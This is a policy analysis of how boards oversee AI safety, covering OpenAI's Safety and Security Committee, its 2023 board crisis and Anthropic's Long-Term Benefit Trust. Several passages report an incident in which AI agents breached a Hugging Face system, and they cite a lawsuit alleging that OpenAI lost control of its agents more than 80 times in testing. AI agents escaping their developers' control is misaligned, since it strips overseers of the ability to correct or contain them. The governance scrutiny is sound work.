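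More is known about the period after the incident. OpenAI (2026) announced that the SSC was overseeing its review and that the company was regularly briefing the committee on the new restrictions and their effects. It also promised to go over the completed review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group. The August technical report adds that the investigation and fixes went through OpenAI's "established safety governance processes", but it does not mention any findings or requested changes from the SSC.

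A full investigation should ask whether anyone warned the SSC in time and whether it had asked the right questions, but the SSC itself was overseeing the investigation. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Both published their own findings, but their job was to examine the models' behavior rather than the board's.

Outsiders may not get answers soon. The breach probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state AI laws, so the public depends on what OpenAI chooses to disclose, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the policy research group IAPS. Investigators may be able to get more. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that California's attorney general is investigating the incident and that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI in October.

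### Time, staff and expertise

The SSC's members are part-time directors with other jobs. If five members each gave the committee one day a week, their combined time would equal that of one full-time employee. According to Not For Private Gain, the agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The directors have to rely on someone else to decide which of those messages and files matter.

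The original 2024 committee had more technical knowledge because senior employees sat on it. Removing them made the committee more independent of management, but its members lost colleagues who could tell them what a report had left out.

OpenAI restored some of that expertise in September 2026 by adding Paul Christiano to the SSC. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would also observe the Group's board meetings without a vote. He should be able to spot an inadequate test much faster than a director with no technical background. But he also advises the US government on AI, so he is unlikely to work on the committee full-time.

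The committee's lack of staff may be a bigger problem. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those it has announced work on grants and general operations. It had not appointed a chief executive. The SSC may well have staff whom OpenAI has not mentioned, but the company has not published any figures on the committee's staffing.

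Paragraph 13 of the California memorandum should help, because it requires the Group to provide the Foundation with the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, under a Support and Services Agreement. That agreement is not public, and Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the requirement. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose how much money, how many people and what access to its technology the SSC receives.

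Even generous support under paragraph 13 could leave the SSC dependent on management. If the Group lends it three analysts who will return to their old teams next year, those analysts may hesitate to embarrass their future managers. The committee would do better to spend the money on hiring its own analysts, with their own access to test results. Two or three good analysts could probably help it more than another formal right, since they could read the full write-up and notice what was missing from page 30.

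Outside evaluators can supply some of the same information. METR and Redwood examined the models' behavior after the Hugging Face breach. On September 12, Altman publicly committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. But the company controls that access and can narrow it after an unwelcome finding. The SSC would have a more dependable source of information if it chose the evaluators itself and received their reports at the same time as management.

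### Three dismissed employees write to the committee

Employees could also warn the SSC directly. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

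On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press and said they had worked with outsiders only as their jobs required. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to outside evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to set clear rules for employees who work with outside safety groups.

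OpenAI disputes their account. It said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company also denied firing them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which summarizes a CNBC report. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

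The three employees' own explanations differ. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she said she had asked IT to remove it. According to the letter, Balesni had talked with executives and board members about his work on agreements between AI companies, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

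The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting confidential information, especially about security, and it may have evidence it cannot publish. But the letter's warning about fear among staff could be correct even if the dismissals were justified. Employees who cannot tell what their colleagues did wrong will tend to share less, and a researcher with an early, uncertain warning has the most to lose by passing it on.

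A private channel to the SSC would avoid part of this conflict, because a researcher who writes to the committee is not giving information to an outsider. Balesni's account suggests some researchers could already talk to individual directors. The committee could make such contact routine by meeting safety staff without their managers present. OpenAI would also have to state in its confidentiality rules that employees may take any document to the committee.

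## Independence: who appoints and removes the overseers

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's full board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days, he was reinstated and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The board had direct control, the strongest of the five arrangements described earlier, and nobody could lawfully overrule it. It still gave in to pressure from employees, investors and a commercial partner, none of whom had a vote. The SSC is a committee of the same nonprofit's board, so its independence depends partly on whether that board could withstand similar pressure today.

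### How the board lost in 2023

At the time, the nonprofit controlled the whole business and had no stockholders. Its board had shrunk to six people after three resignations earlier that year. Two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other four were Helen Toner, a policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, who now sits on the SSC; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The bylaws let a majority remove a director without notice or a meeting, so four directors could remove another by signing their consent.

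Testimony in *Musk v. Altman* has shown how those four people reached their decision. Toner said it began when Sutskever asked to talk and described serious concerns about Altman's honesty (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Sutskever had been thinking about the problem for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He gave the board a 52-page memo that drew on screenshots and other material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The outside directors had known very little before this. Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter.

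On November 16, all four signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They announced the next day that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had completed the legal steps, but they still needed other people's cooperation.

The directors first lost Murati's support. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours that weekend about whether he could return. Toner testified that Murati did not want the interim job unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati could have done that herself by telling her staff that her own concerns had contributed to the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". On November 19 the directors replaced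 her with an outsider, Emmett Shear.

Microsoft, which had invested about $10 billion in OpenAI, partly in computing credits, then made it easy for the staff to leave. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. He testified, according to Courthouse News, that he could not get clear answers from the directors and feared a mass departure. He also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk. His offer meant that employees who resigned in protest could move together and continue their work instead of giving up a salary and an unfinished project.

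More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to do so. Murati's name came first. The employees had money at stake because the crisis jeopardized a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But some had other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a long-term safety team, told the jury she signed because she expected Microsoft to care even less about safety, according to trial coverage reposted by Sarkari Forms.

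Sutskever then signed the letter too. The three other directors could still have outvoted him, so the board kept its legal authority. But using it would have left the nonprofit in control of a company with almost no staff, so they negotiated. Altman returned as chief executive, and D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley, who had joined in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure, resigned. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after a law firm's investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

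There is reason for some caution about the trial record, because Musk's lawyers were using these witnesses to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) notes. It is also unclear whether the dispute was about safety. Toner described a pattern of deceit and resistance to the board's oversight, while Murati called her own concerns "completely management related".

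### Bad execution or a weak structure

One explanation is that the directors had enough power but used it badly. They gave Altman a few minutes' warning, gave Microsoft little notice and never explained their decision in detail. Altman testified that they offered him little justification beyond saying he had lacked candor, according to Quartz (2026). A board with a willing successor, a published account of its reasons and Murati's public support might well have prevailed.

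The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita was more pessimistic, arguing in December 2023 that even inventive governance structures struggle to restrain the profit motive, because the people who supply a company's money and talent keep their influence regardless of its charter. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, makes a similar argument about companies with a social purpose, emphasizing the bargaining power of star employees and large investors, who are very hard to replace.

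Tallarita's explanation seems closer to the truth, though the directors' mistakes made things much worse. Better preparation would have persuaded some of the staff to stay, but they would still have been free to leave, and Microsoft could still have hired them.

A safety committee needs much less cooperation to delay a model than a board needs to replace a chief executive. Replacing a chief executive requires someone to take the job and staff to work for a stranger, while a delay only requires staff not to release the model. Few of them would resign over two weeks. But if the SSC held back OpenAI's main product for a year, it would threaten the value of everyone's shares, and the pressure of November 2023 could easily return. The committee would then need support from the rest of the Foundation's board.

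### Nine people on both boards

The Foundation's board, which appoints the Group's directors, had 11 members in late October 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, and all but two of them also sat on the Group's board. The two exceptions were Christiano and Kolter, who chairs the SSC. The other nine seem to make up the Group's entire board, so when the Foundation considers replacing a Group director, nine of the 11 people deciding are judging themselves and their colleagues.

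The Foundation has no stockholders, so its directors presumably choose their own successors. If the majority rule that the board used against Altman and Brockman still applies, any six of the nine shared directors could also remove Kolter and Christiano. The agreements with the attorneys general would require replacements from outside the Group's board, but the shared directors would pick them.

The SSC has a similar imbalance. If D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman are still members, as they were in September 2024, three of its five members are shared directors. Kolter and Christiano would need to persuade at least one of them to get a majority.

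The Group's other stockholders also have some power over its board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that a two-thirds vote of the shares can remove a director, although the other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. On a board of nine, that means three directors a year. Only the Foundation can appoint their replacements, and its large block of shares can also make removal difficult. If its stake has fallen from 26% to about 22%, the low end of Not For Private Gain's estimates, investors would need about 86% of the remaining shares to remove a director over its objection.

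### Christiano's appointment

Paragraph 14 of the California memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have at least one Foundation director, besides the SSC's chair, who was not on the Group's board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two new directors, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, but put them on both boards. Christiano's appointment on September 9 met the requirement less than two months before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the "bare minimum" and suspects the appointment was a public relations move, since it followed the uproar over the Hugging Face breach.

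The OpenAI Foundation gave a more ambitious reason. It described Christiano as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate, and said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that rapid progress in AI could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he joined the board because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly. He asked outsiders to judge the company by behavior and results they could verify themselves.

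Some people in Christiano's own field were unhappy that he was joining the board. In replies to the version of his post on the forum LessWrong, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, one critic argued that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave with less integrity. Others asked about the non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI used to have departing employees sign. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and had not discussed it publicly before, and said he owned no OpenAI equity.

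By the usual financial tests, he is one of OpenAI's most independent directors. He also has a reputation to protect, so his resignation would attract a lot of attention. But the appointment limits his work for the US government, where he will now recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

### Divided loyalties and outside business interests

On matters other than safety and security, directors who sit on both the Foundation's and the Group's boards have different duties in each role, because only the Group's directors must weigh stockholders' interests. Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious people can keep track of which role they are in. It argues that if these directors become loyal mainly to the Group, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove them would be "effectively meaningless".

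Paragraph 21 of the memorandum requires shared directors to take annual training on their duties. The Group's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers deliver the training. It is not known whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer. Having one would help if the two organizations disagreed.

Not For Private Gain reports that six of the nine shared directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The last column is a guess at how each tie might affect a director's view of a delay.

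| Director | Commercial tie | What a delayed release might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Runs OpenAI; holds stakes in companies that deal with it, including Helion Energy | Slower growth for OpenAI and its suppliers |
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models | Later access to a better model |
| Adam D'Angelo, SSC member | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer | Later access to a better model |
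| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers | Possibly weaker demand for data centers |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer | Later access, but more time to prepare for new hacking tools |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer | The same as for Nubank |

*OpenAI Report Card* adds figures from the trial. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the 2025 agreement, when Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion, and the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation.

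None of this shows that a director has ever put a private interest ahead of safety. A bank that uses ChatGPT will hardly notice a two-week delay, and banks have more reason than most companies to fear a model that is good at hacking. D'Angelo's position is the most awkward because he sits on the SSC, which decides whether to delay the models his company buys.

The memorandum requires a majority of the Group's directors to be independent, but it lets the Group's board decide who qualifies. An independent director cannot be an employee or a manager and must have no relationship or interest that, "in the determination of the PBC Board", could compromise their judgment. Eight of the nine directors are independent if only Altman fails this test, but if all six with commercial ties fail, only three are and OpenAI is in breach. The nine directors judge their own independence, and OpenAI has not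 published their reasoning.

The Foundation also has its own financial interest. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report, attributes about $26.8 billion of the value of the Foundation's stake at the end of 2025 to rights to further shares. According to Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement, the Foundation receives additional shares if the value of the Group's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this could bias the SSC toward speed. A director with no private investments might want a quick release because it would eventually pay for more medical research.

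### The case for shared directors

The overlap does give the Foundation's board regular information about the business, which the outside directors of 2023 badly lacked. Shared directors see the Group's budgets, launch plans and internal disputes as part of their ordinary work. A fully separate Foundation board would depend on what the Group chose to send it and what Kolter and Christiano learned as observers. It might be more willing to object to a release but less likely to recognize one that warranted an objection.

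The strongest defense of having directors serve on both boards is the rule that they consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, which gives them the same legal duty in both jobs. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, the rule also bars directors from weighing how a decision would affect its endowment. The SSC's chair, Kolter, sits on only one of the boards, so he at least never has to switch roles.

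But the rule works only if the directors recognize a decision as a safety decision. A choice about next year's computing budget or the timing of a sales campaign may look purely commercial, but it will affect how much time is left for testing. Not For Private Gain also criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit management, argued in Fortune (2026) that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety because the mission does not explicitly mention it.

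A director's motives are also hard to prove, since anyone who votes for a release can cite the mission. Not For Private Gain therefore proposes that the attorneys general require the SSC to document its reasons when it makes each important decision. This would take little effort and would at least make it harder to invent a better reason later.

Regulators are meant to act if the shared directors do not. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) said the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized". The state has since sued the Foundation and the Group over the Hugging Face breach. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more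 than 80 times during testing. It also quotes Christiano's warning about loss of control, without naming him. The suit relies on unfair competition and nuisance law rather than charity law, so it does not directly challenge how the Foundation's directors have done their jobs.

### Expertise against independence

Most people who understand frontier models well have worked for the companies that build them, or hope to. A board that excluded everyone who had worked for these companies would have trouble finding members who could tell a good test from a bad one.

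OpenAI's 2023 board shows the tradeoff between knowing a company well and being independent of it. Sutskever worked there every day, so he knew enough to start the process of removing Altman. He was also more exposed than the others when his colleagues turned against the decision, and he gave in, signing their letter. Toner and McCauley had no jobs at the company to lose and did not sign, but they had learned about a major product launch late or by accident.

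Tallarita's analysis uses cognitive distance, meaning how differently people see and interpret the same facts. Directors who think too much alike will miss the same dangers, but those who think too differently may not understand one another well enough to decide anything. He recommends a balance, which is sensible but does not tell a company whom to appoint.

Having Kolter and Christiano on the board is a reasonable attempt at that balance. When OpenAI appointed Kolter, it called him "an invaluable technical director" because of his research on AI safety and the robustness of models. He came from a university, and Christiano knows from the inside how research at OpenAI can go wrong. But there are only two of them, and directors who mostly run or advise large businesses hold the other nine seats. Even if the Foundation's board added three more people like them, the shared directors would still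 have nine of its 14 votes. To change who controls the Foundation, OpenAI would have to take some of those nine off one of the two boards. It could also let people outside the company choose directors, as Anthropic does with a trust.

### What a share listing would change

Scripps News reported in *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) that OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026 for a stock market listing. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the appointments of Vélez and Vince to a possible listing in 2027.

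If the company were listed and its shares fell 8% on the afternoon the SSC delayed a model, every employee and investor could calculate how much the decision had cost them. The directors may not legally consider that loss in a safety decision, but they would certainly hear about it. In November 2023, employees fought for their shares even though the shares were hard to sell. After a listing, employees who had already sold shares would have less to lose from a delay, though the company would probably keep paying its staff partly in stock.

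Selling new shares would also shrink the Foundation's percentage. A stockholder acting alone needs just over a third of the votes to block a director's removal. If the Foundation's stake is around 22%, it already needs allies with about another 11%. If its stake fell to 15%, it would need allies with more than 18%. Most directors would still be protected because only a third of the board can be removed each year, and the Foundation would still choose the replacements, provided its special shares keep their powers. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that they will.

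If OpenAI went public, it would have to tell investors which directors it considers independent and which of their companies do business with it, so the Group's board would have to defend its findings in public. Stock exchanges also set tests of independence and normally require a majority of independent directors. But they exempt companies from the majority requirement if one holder controls more than half the votes for directors, and OpenAI might qualify because the Foundation appoints the whole board. In that case, the 2025 agreements, which define independence more flexibly, would remain the main safeguard.

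## How other AI companies arrange board oversight

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already gone public, as OpenAI still plans to do. It priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Trading began the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the amount raised at a record $81.3 billion. Eleven days after trading began, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its newest model by six weeks.

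Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. A trust picks most of the company's directors, the founders control most other stockholder votes, and managers decide when to release a model. Managers also make release decisions at Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, which have no such trust.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Like OpenAI Group, Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and only its stockholders can elect, remove or sue its directors. Anthropic gave the stockholders' exclusive powers as its reason for creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023. The trust has five seats for people with no financial interest in the company and is meant to make sure Anthropic balances profit against the public benefit responsibly.

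Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock. The trust and the founders each hold a single special share.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
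| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |

General matters include electing the directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' Class F share pays no dividends, and issuing more stock does not dilute it. The founders can therefore keep control after giving away most of their wealth, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes split the same way as the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

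The trust's right to fill four of the seven board seats has no expiration date, but a vacancy can leave it without a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by a user called loops (2026), found in early October that the trust had filled only three of its seats, because a director had resigned in May. The other three directors were chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei would have won any vote that split three to three. Anthropic planned a new charter for the listing, and the tie-break rule may have changed.

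Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the proposed charter adds further approval requirements for one of the trust's seats. If someone else can reject the trust's candidate for that seat, the trust fully controls only three of the seven seats.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and the trustees now elect their own successors. Of the original five, only Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, remains. Paul Christiano, another of the five, has since joined OpenAI's SSC. By late October the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, because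 these trustees could probably tell whether a chief executive was evading a question but would need help to judge whether a hacking test was any good.

### How the trust can be overruled

Anthropic called the trust an experiment in 2023 and included a way to undo it. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic argued that such structures are rarely right on the first try. It set the required supermajority to rise as the trust gained power.

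Outsiders could not read the trust agreement for three years, until Anthropic filed it with the S-1. Mowshowitz reads the filing as now letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. That would give employees a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used against their board in November 2023. Employees who believe in the company's mission might well protect the trust. But they also own stock, and the trustees would most need protection in a dispute that was costing everyone money.

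The trust agreement is hard for other investors to enforce. According to Sharma, an investor or group can sue only after holding at least 10% of the voting shares (not counting the founders' special share or any shares the trustees own) for a year, and must keep that stake throughout the case. Even if only half of Anthropic's stock carries votes, 10% of that half would be worth about $75 billion at the offering price. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can enforce the agreement without meeting this test.

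The listing lowered the threshold for suing directors over the company's public purpose to $2 million in shares. A small fund could therefore challenge a reckless release as a breach of the directors' duty, but it could not challenge an attempt to weaken the trust as a breach of the trust agreement.

### Who decides on a release

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 explicitly denies the trust's trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Their influence comes from choosing directors and giving advice. They also get advance notice of certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

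Managers make release decisions under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting plans for development or release. Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. Kaplan is also a co-founder, so if he still holds the post, both people who decide on releases are part-owners of the founders' special share.

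At Anthropic, managers have mostly made these decisions and then informed the board. The October 2024 version of the policy required managers to share a decision to proceed, and the reports behind it, with the board and the trust before going ahead, but it did not require anyone's consent. The board had to approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the trust. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the current governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones.

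The current policy does require consent in one situation. If a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, managers might argue that releasing it would add little danger because competitors already sell equally capable models. Sharma reports that when a decision to proceed relies heavily on that argument, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report, which sets out the dangers of Anthropic's models and its reasons for continuing. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, says approval is necessary if the decision relies even partly on that argument.

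The difference matters because managers write the report. If they conclude that a model's risk is low in absolute terms, they don't need approval from either body. An overconfident chief executive would therefore face less outside control than one who admitted the danger and pointed to competitors.

This approval right became more important in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful companies pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. It now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow on its own. Without a firm limit to help them decide when to object,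 the directors have to judge for themselves whether competition justifies accepting more risk.

The trust also has better access to information than it used to. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve or reject the reviewers managers propose, and that managers have had to brief it regularly. An outside review can give trustees who are not AI specialists a second opinion that doesn't come from the people who want to launch.

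Anthropic also has a board safety and risk committee, which helps oversee the safety and security of its models, according to Sharma's account of the company's S-1. The committee has no veto in the release process he describes from the filing. The company's Frontier Red Team, a group of employees, studies each model for abilities that could help hackers. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to release, delay, restrict or withhold the model.

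In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had not seen any explicit mandate in the prospectus to defer to the board on such questions. On the public evidence, the committee is on the second step of the five-step scale, with a right to information and review. The SSC is two steps higher because it has a right of approval.

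In the Friday release example, an Anthropic safety committee that found the hacking test inadequate could tell the chief executive and ask for a two-week delay. If he refused, the committee would have to go to the full board, where it would need four votes out of seven. The trustees could replace the directors they had appointed, though probably not by Friday, and they could not order a delay unless the release depended on the argument about competitors.

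### The six-week delay

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would hold back its latest model and limit its use by employees. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers that detect misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The company also wanted stronger monitoring before its staff had full use of a frontier model. Amodei said the delay could continue if he and his colleagues were not satisfied with their progress by January.

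The decision covered release and also internal use, where the SSC's powers are least clear. It was also expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's amended filing that Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. Most customers will presumably keep paying for the existing models, so the delay will cost only a fraction of that. But Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing, and it owes much of this whether or not a model is released on time.

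Amodei described the delay as the company's decision and did not credit the board, its committee or the trust. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the authority to make that decision, and presumably they could also end the delay. The full board could overrule them on either decision. The trustees could not directly reverse or extend the delay, but they could pressure the directors they appoint.

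The S-1 warns public investors, who hold Class A shares, that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. The best argument for the founders' special share is that investors angry about a six-week delay cannot vote the founders out, but the share would protect the founders just as well if they released a model too early.

The announcement is good evidence that Anthropic's managers will accept a costly delay. It doesn't show how well the company's oversight works, because management wanted the delay. A harder test would come in January if Amodei decided that the safeguards were ready and the safety and risk committee disagreed. Sharma suggests that boards settle such disputes in advance by specifying who can pause a release, who can override the pause, and what reasons they must record before the release. He also suggests that the chief financial officer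 estimate the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. A committee is more likely to insist on a delay if it knows the company can afford one.

### Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the plan for dealing with a dangerous capability goes to internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council. Employees and executives sit on these councils, which therefore resemble OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group more than the SSC.

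Alphabet's board has mainly handled AI risks through a committee that also oversaw the company's accounts. In 2025, Alphabet settled a derivative suit about antitrust violations, not AI, by agreeing to create a separate risk and compliance committee and spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. As at Caremark and Boeing, the board added the committee because of a lawsuit rather than on its own initiative.

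Microsoft has no controlling stockholder. Its board assigns responsible AI to a committee on environmental, social and public policy, which also covers several other large subjects. Under Microsoft's 2025 Frontier Governance Framework, executive officers or people they designate decide whether to deploy a high-risk model.

Microsoft and OpenAI also used to share a Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed major releases of OpenAI's technology. Such a panel can use its right to approve releases only if it learns about them beforehand. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the panel's approval. Microsoft first disputed the account and later acknowledged the tests.

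Meta has the strongest committee of the four companies, but it deals with privacy. In a 2019 settlement over misuse of personal data, the US Federal Trade Commission fined the company, then called Facebook, $5 billion and required it to set up an independent privacy committee of directors. An independent nominating committee picks the members, and only a supermajority of the board can remove them. The privacy committee approves the company's privacy compliance officers, and nobody else, including chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, can fire them. An outside assessor also reports to the privacy committee.

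The FTC's order addresses two weaknesses that recur in AI companies' arrangements. An ordinary board can abolish a committee by resolution, but Meta's directors would violate a federal order if they abolished theirs. The order also lets only the committee fire the compliance officers, which makes them more likely to bring it bad news. An AI regulator could copy both features. However, the order does not give the committee a general power to stop products, and it covers privacy, which may not be at issue when a chatbot helps someone build a weapon.

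Under Meta's February 2025 AI framework, a leadership team decides whether to approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Zuckerberg controls about 61% of shareholder votes, so he could eventually replace any director who tried to overrule that team.

Elon Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation, but it had dropped that status by May 2024. SpaceX, which Musk also controls, bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. The 2025 version of xAI's risk framework makes named employees, called "risk owners," responsible for particular risks. This makes accountability clear, but a risk owner who objects to a release is an employee disagreeing with Musk, the controlling stockholder.

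Some stockholders have tried to get boards more involved in AI oversight. At Alphabet's 2024 annual meeting, Trillium Asset Management proposed writing AI oversight into the audit committee's charter. The same year, Amazon's stockholders voted by a wide margin against creating a board committee on AI. At Alphabet and Meta, such a proposal cannot pass unless the founders support it, so the vote mostly lets other investors register an opinion. The same would be true at Anthropic as long as its founders vote together.

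### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

The December 2025 paper *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyze and treat risks, and how they govern that process, including through board oversight.

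The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35% overall. A company that combined the best practices from all of them would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or said what capabilities would make them pause development. Without such limits, a board committee has no agreed standard to hold managers to.

The scores measure what companies have written down, which can be seriously misleading about board oversight. A score based only on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would be too low for the SSC, because the committee's power to halt a release comes from other documents. It is just as easy to score a company too high, since the board review its framework promises may be cursory. The scores also don't measure who controls the directors, which depends on a charter and a trust agreement at Anthropic and on Mark Zuckerberg's shares at Meta.

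### Whether structure has changed conduct

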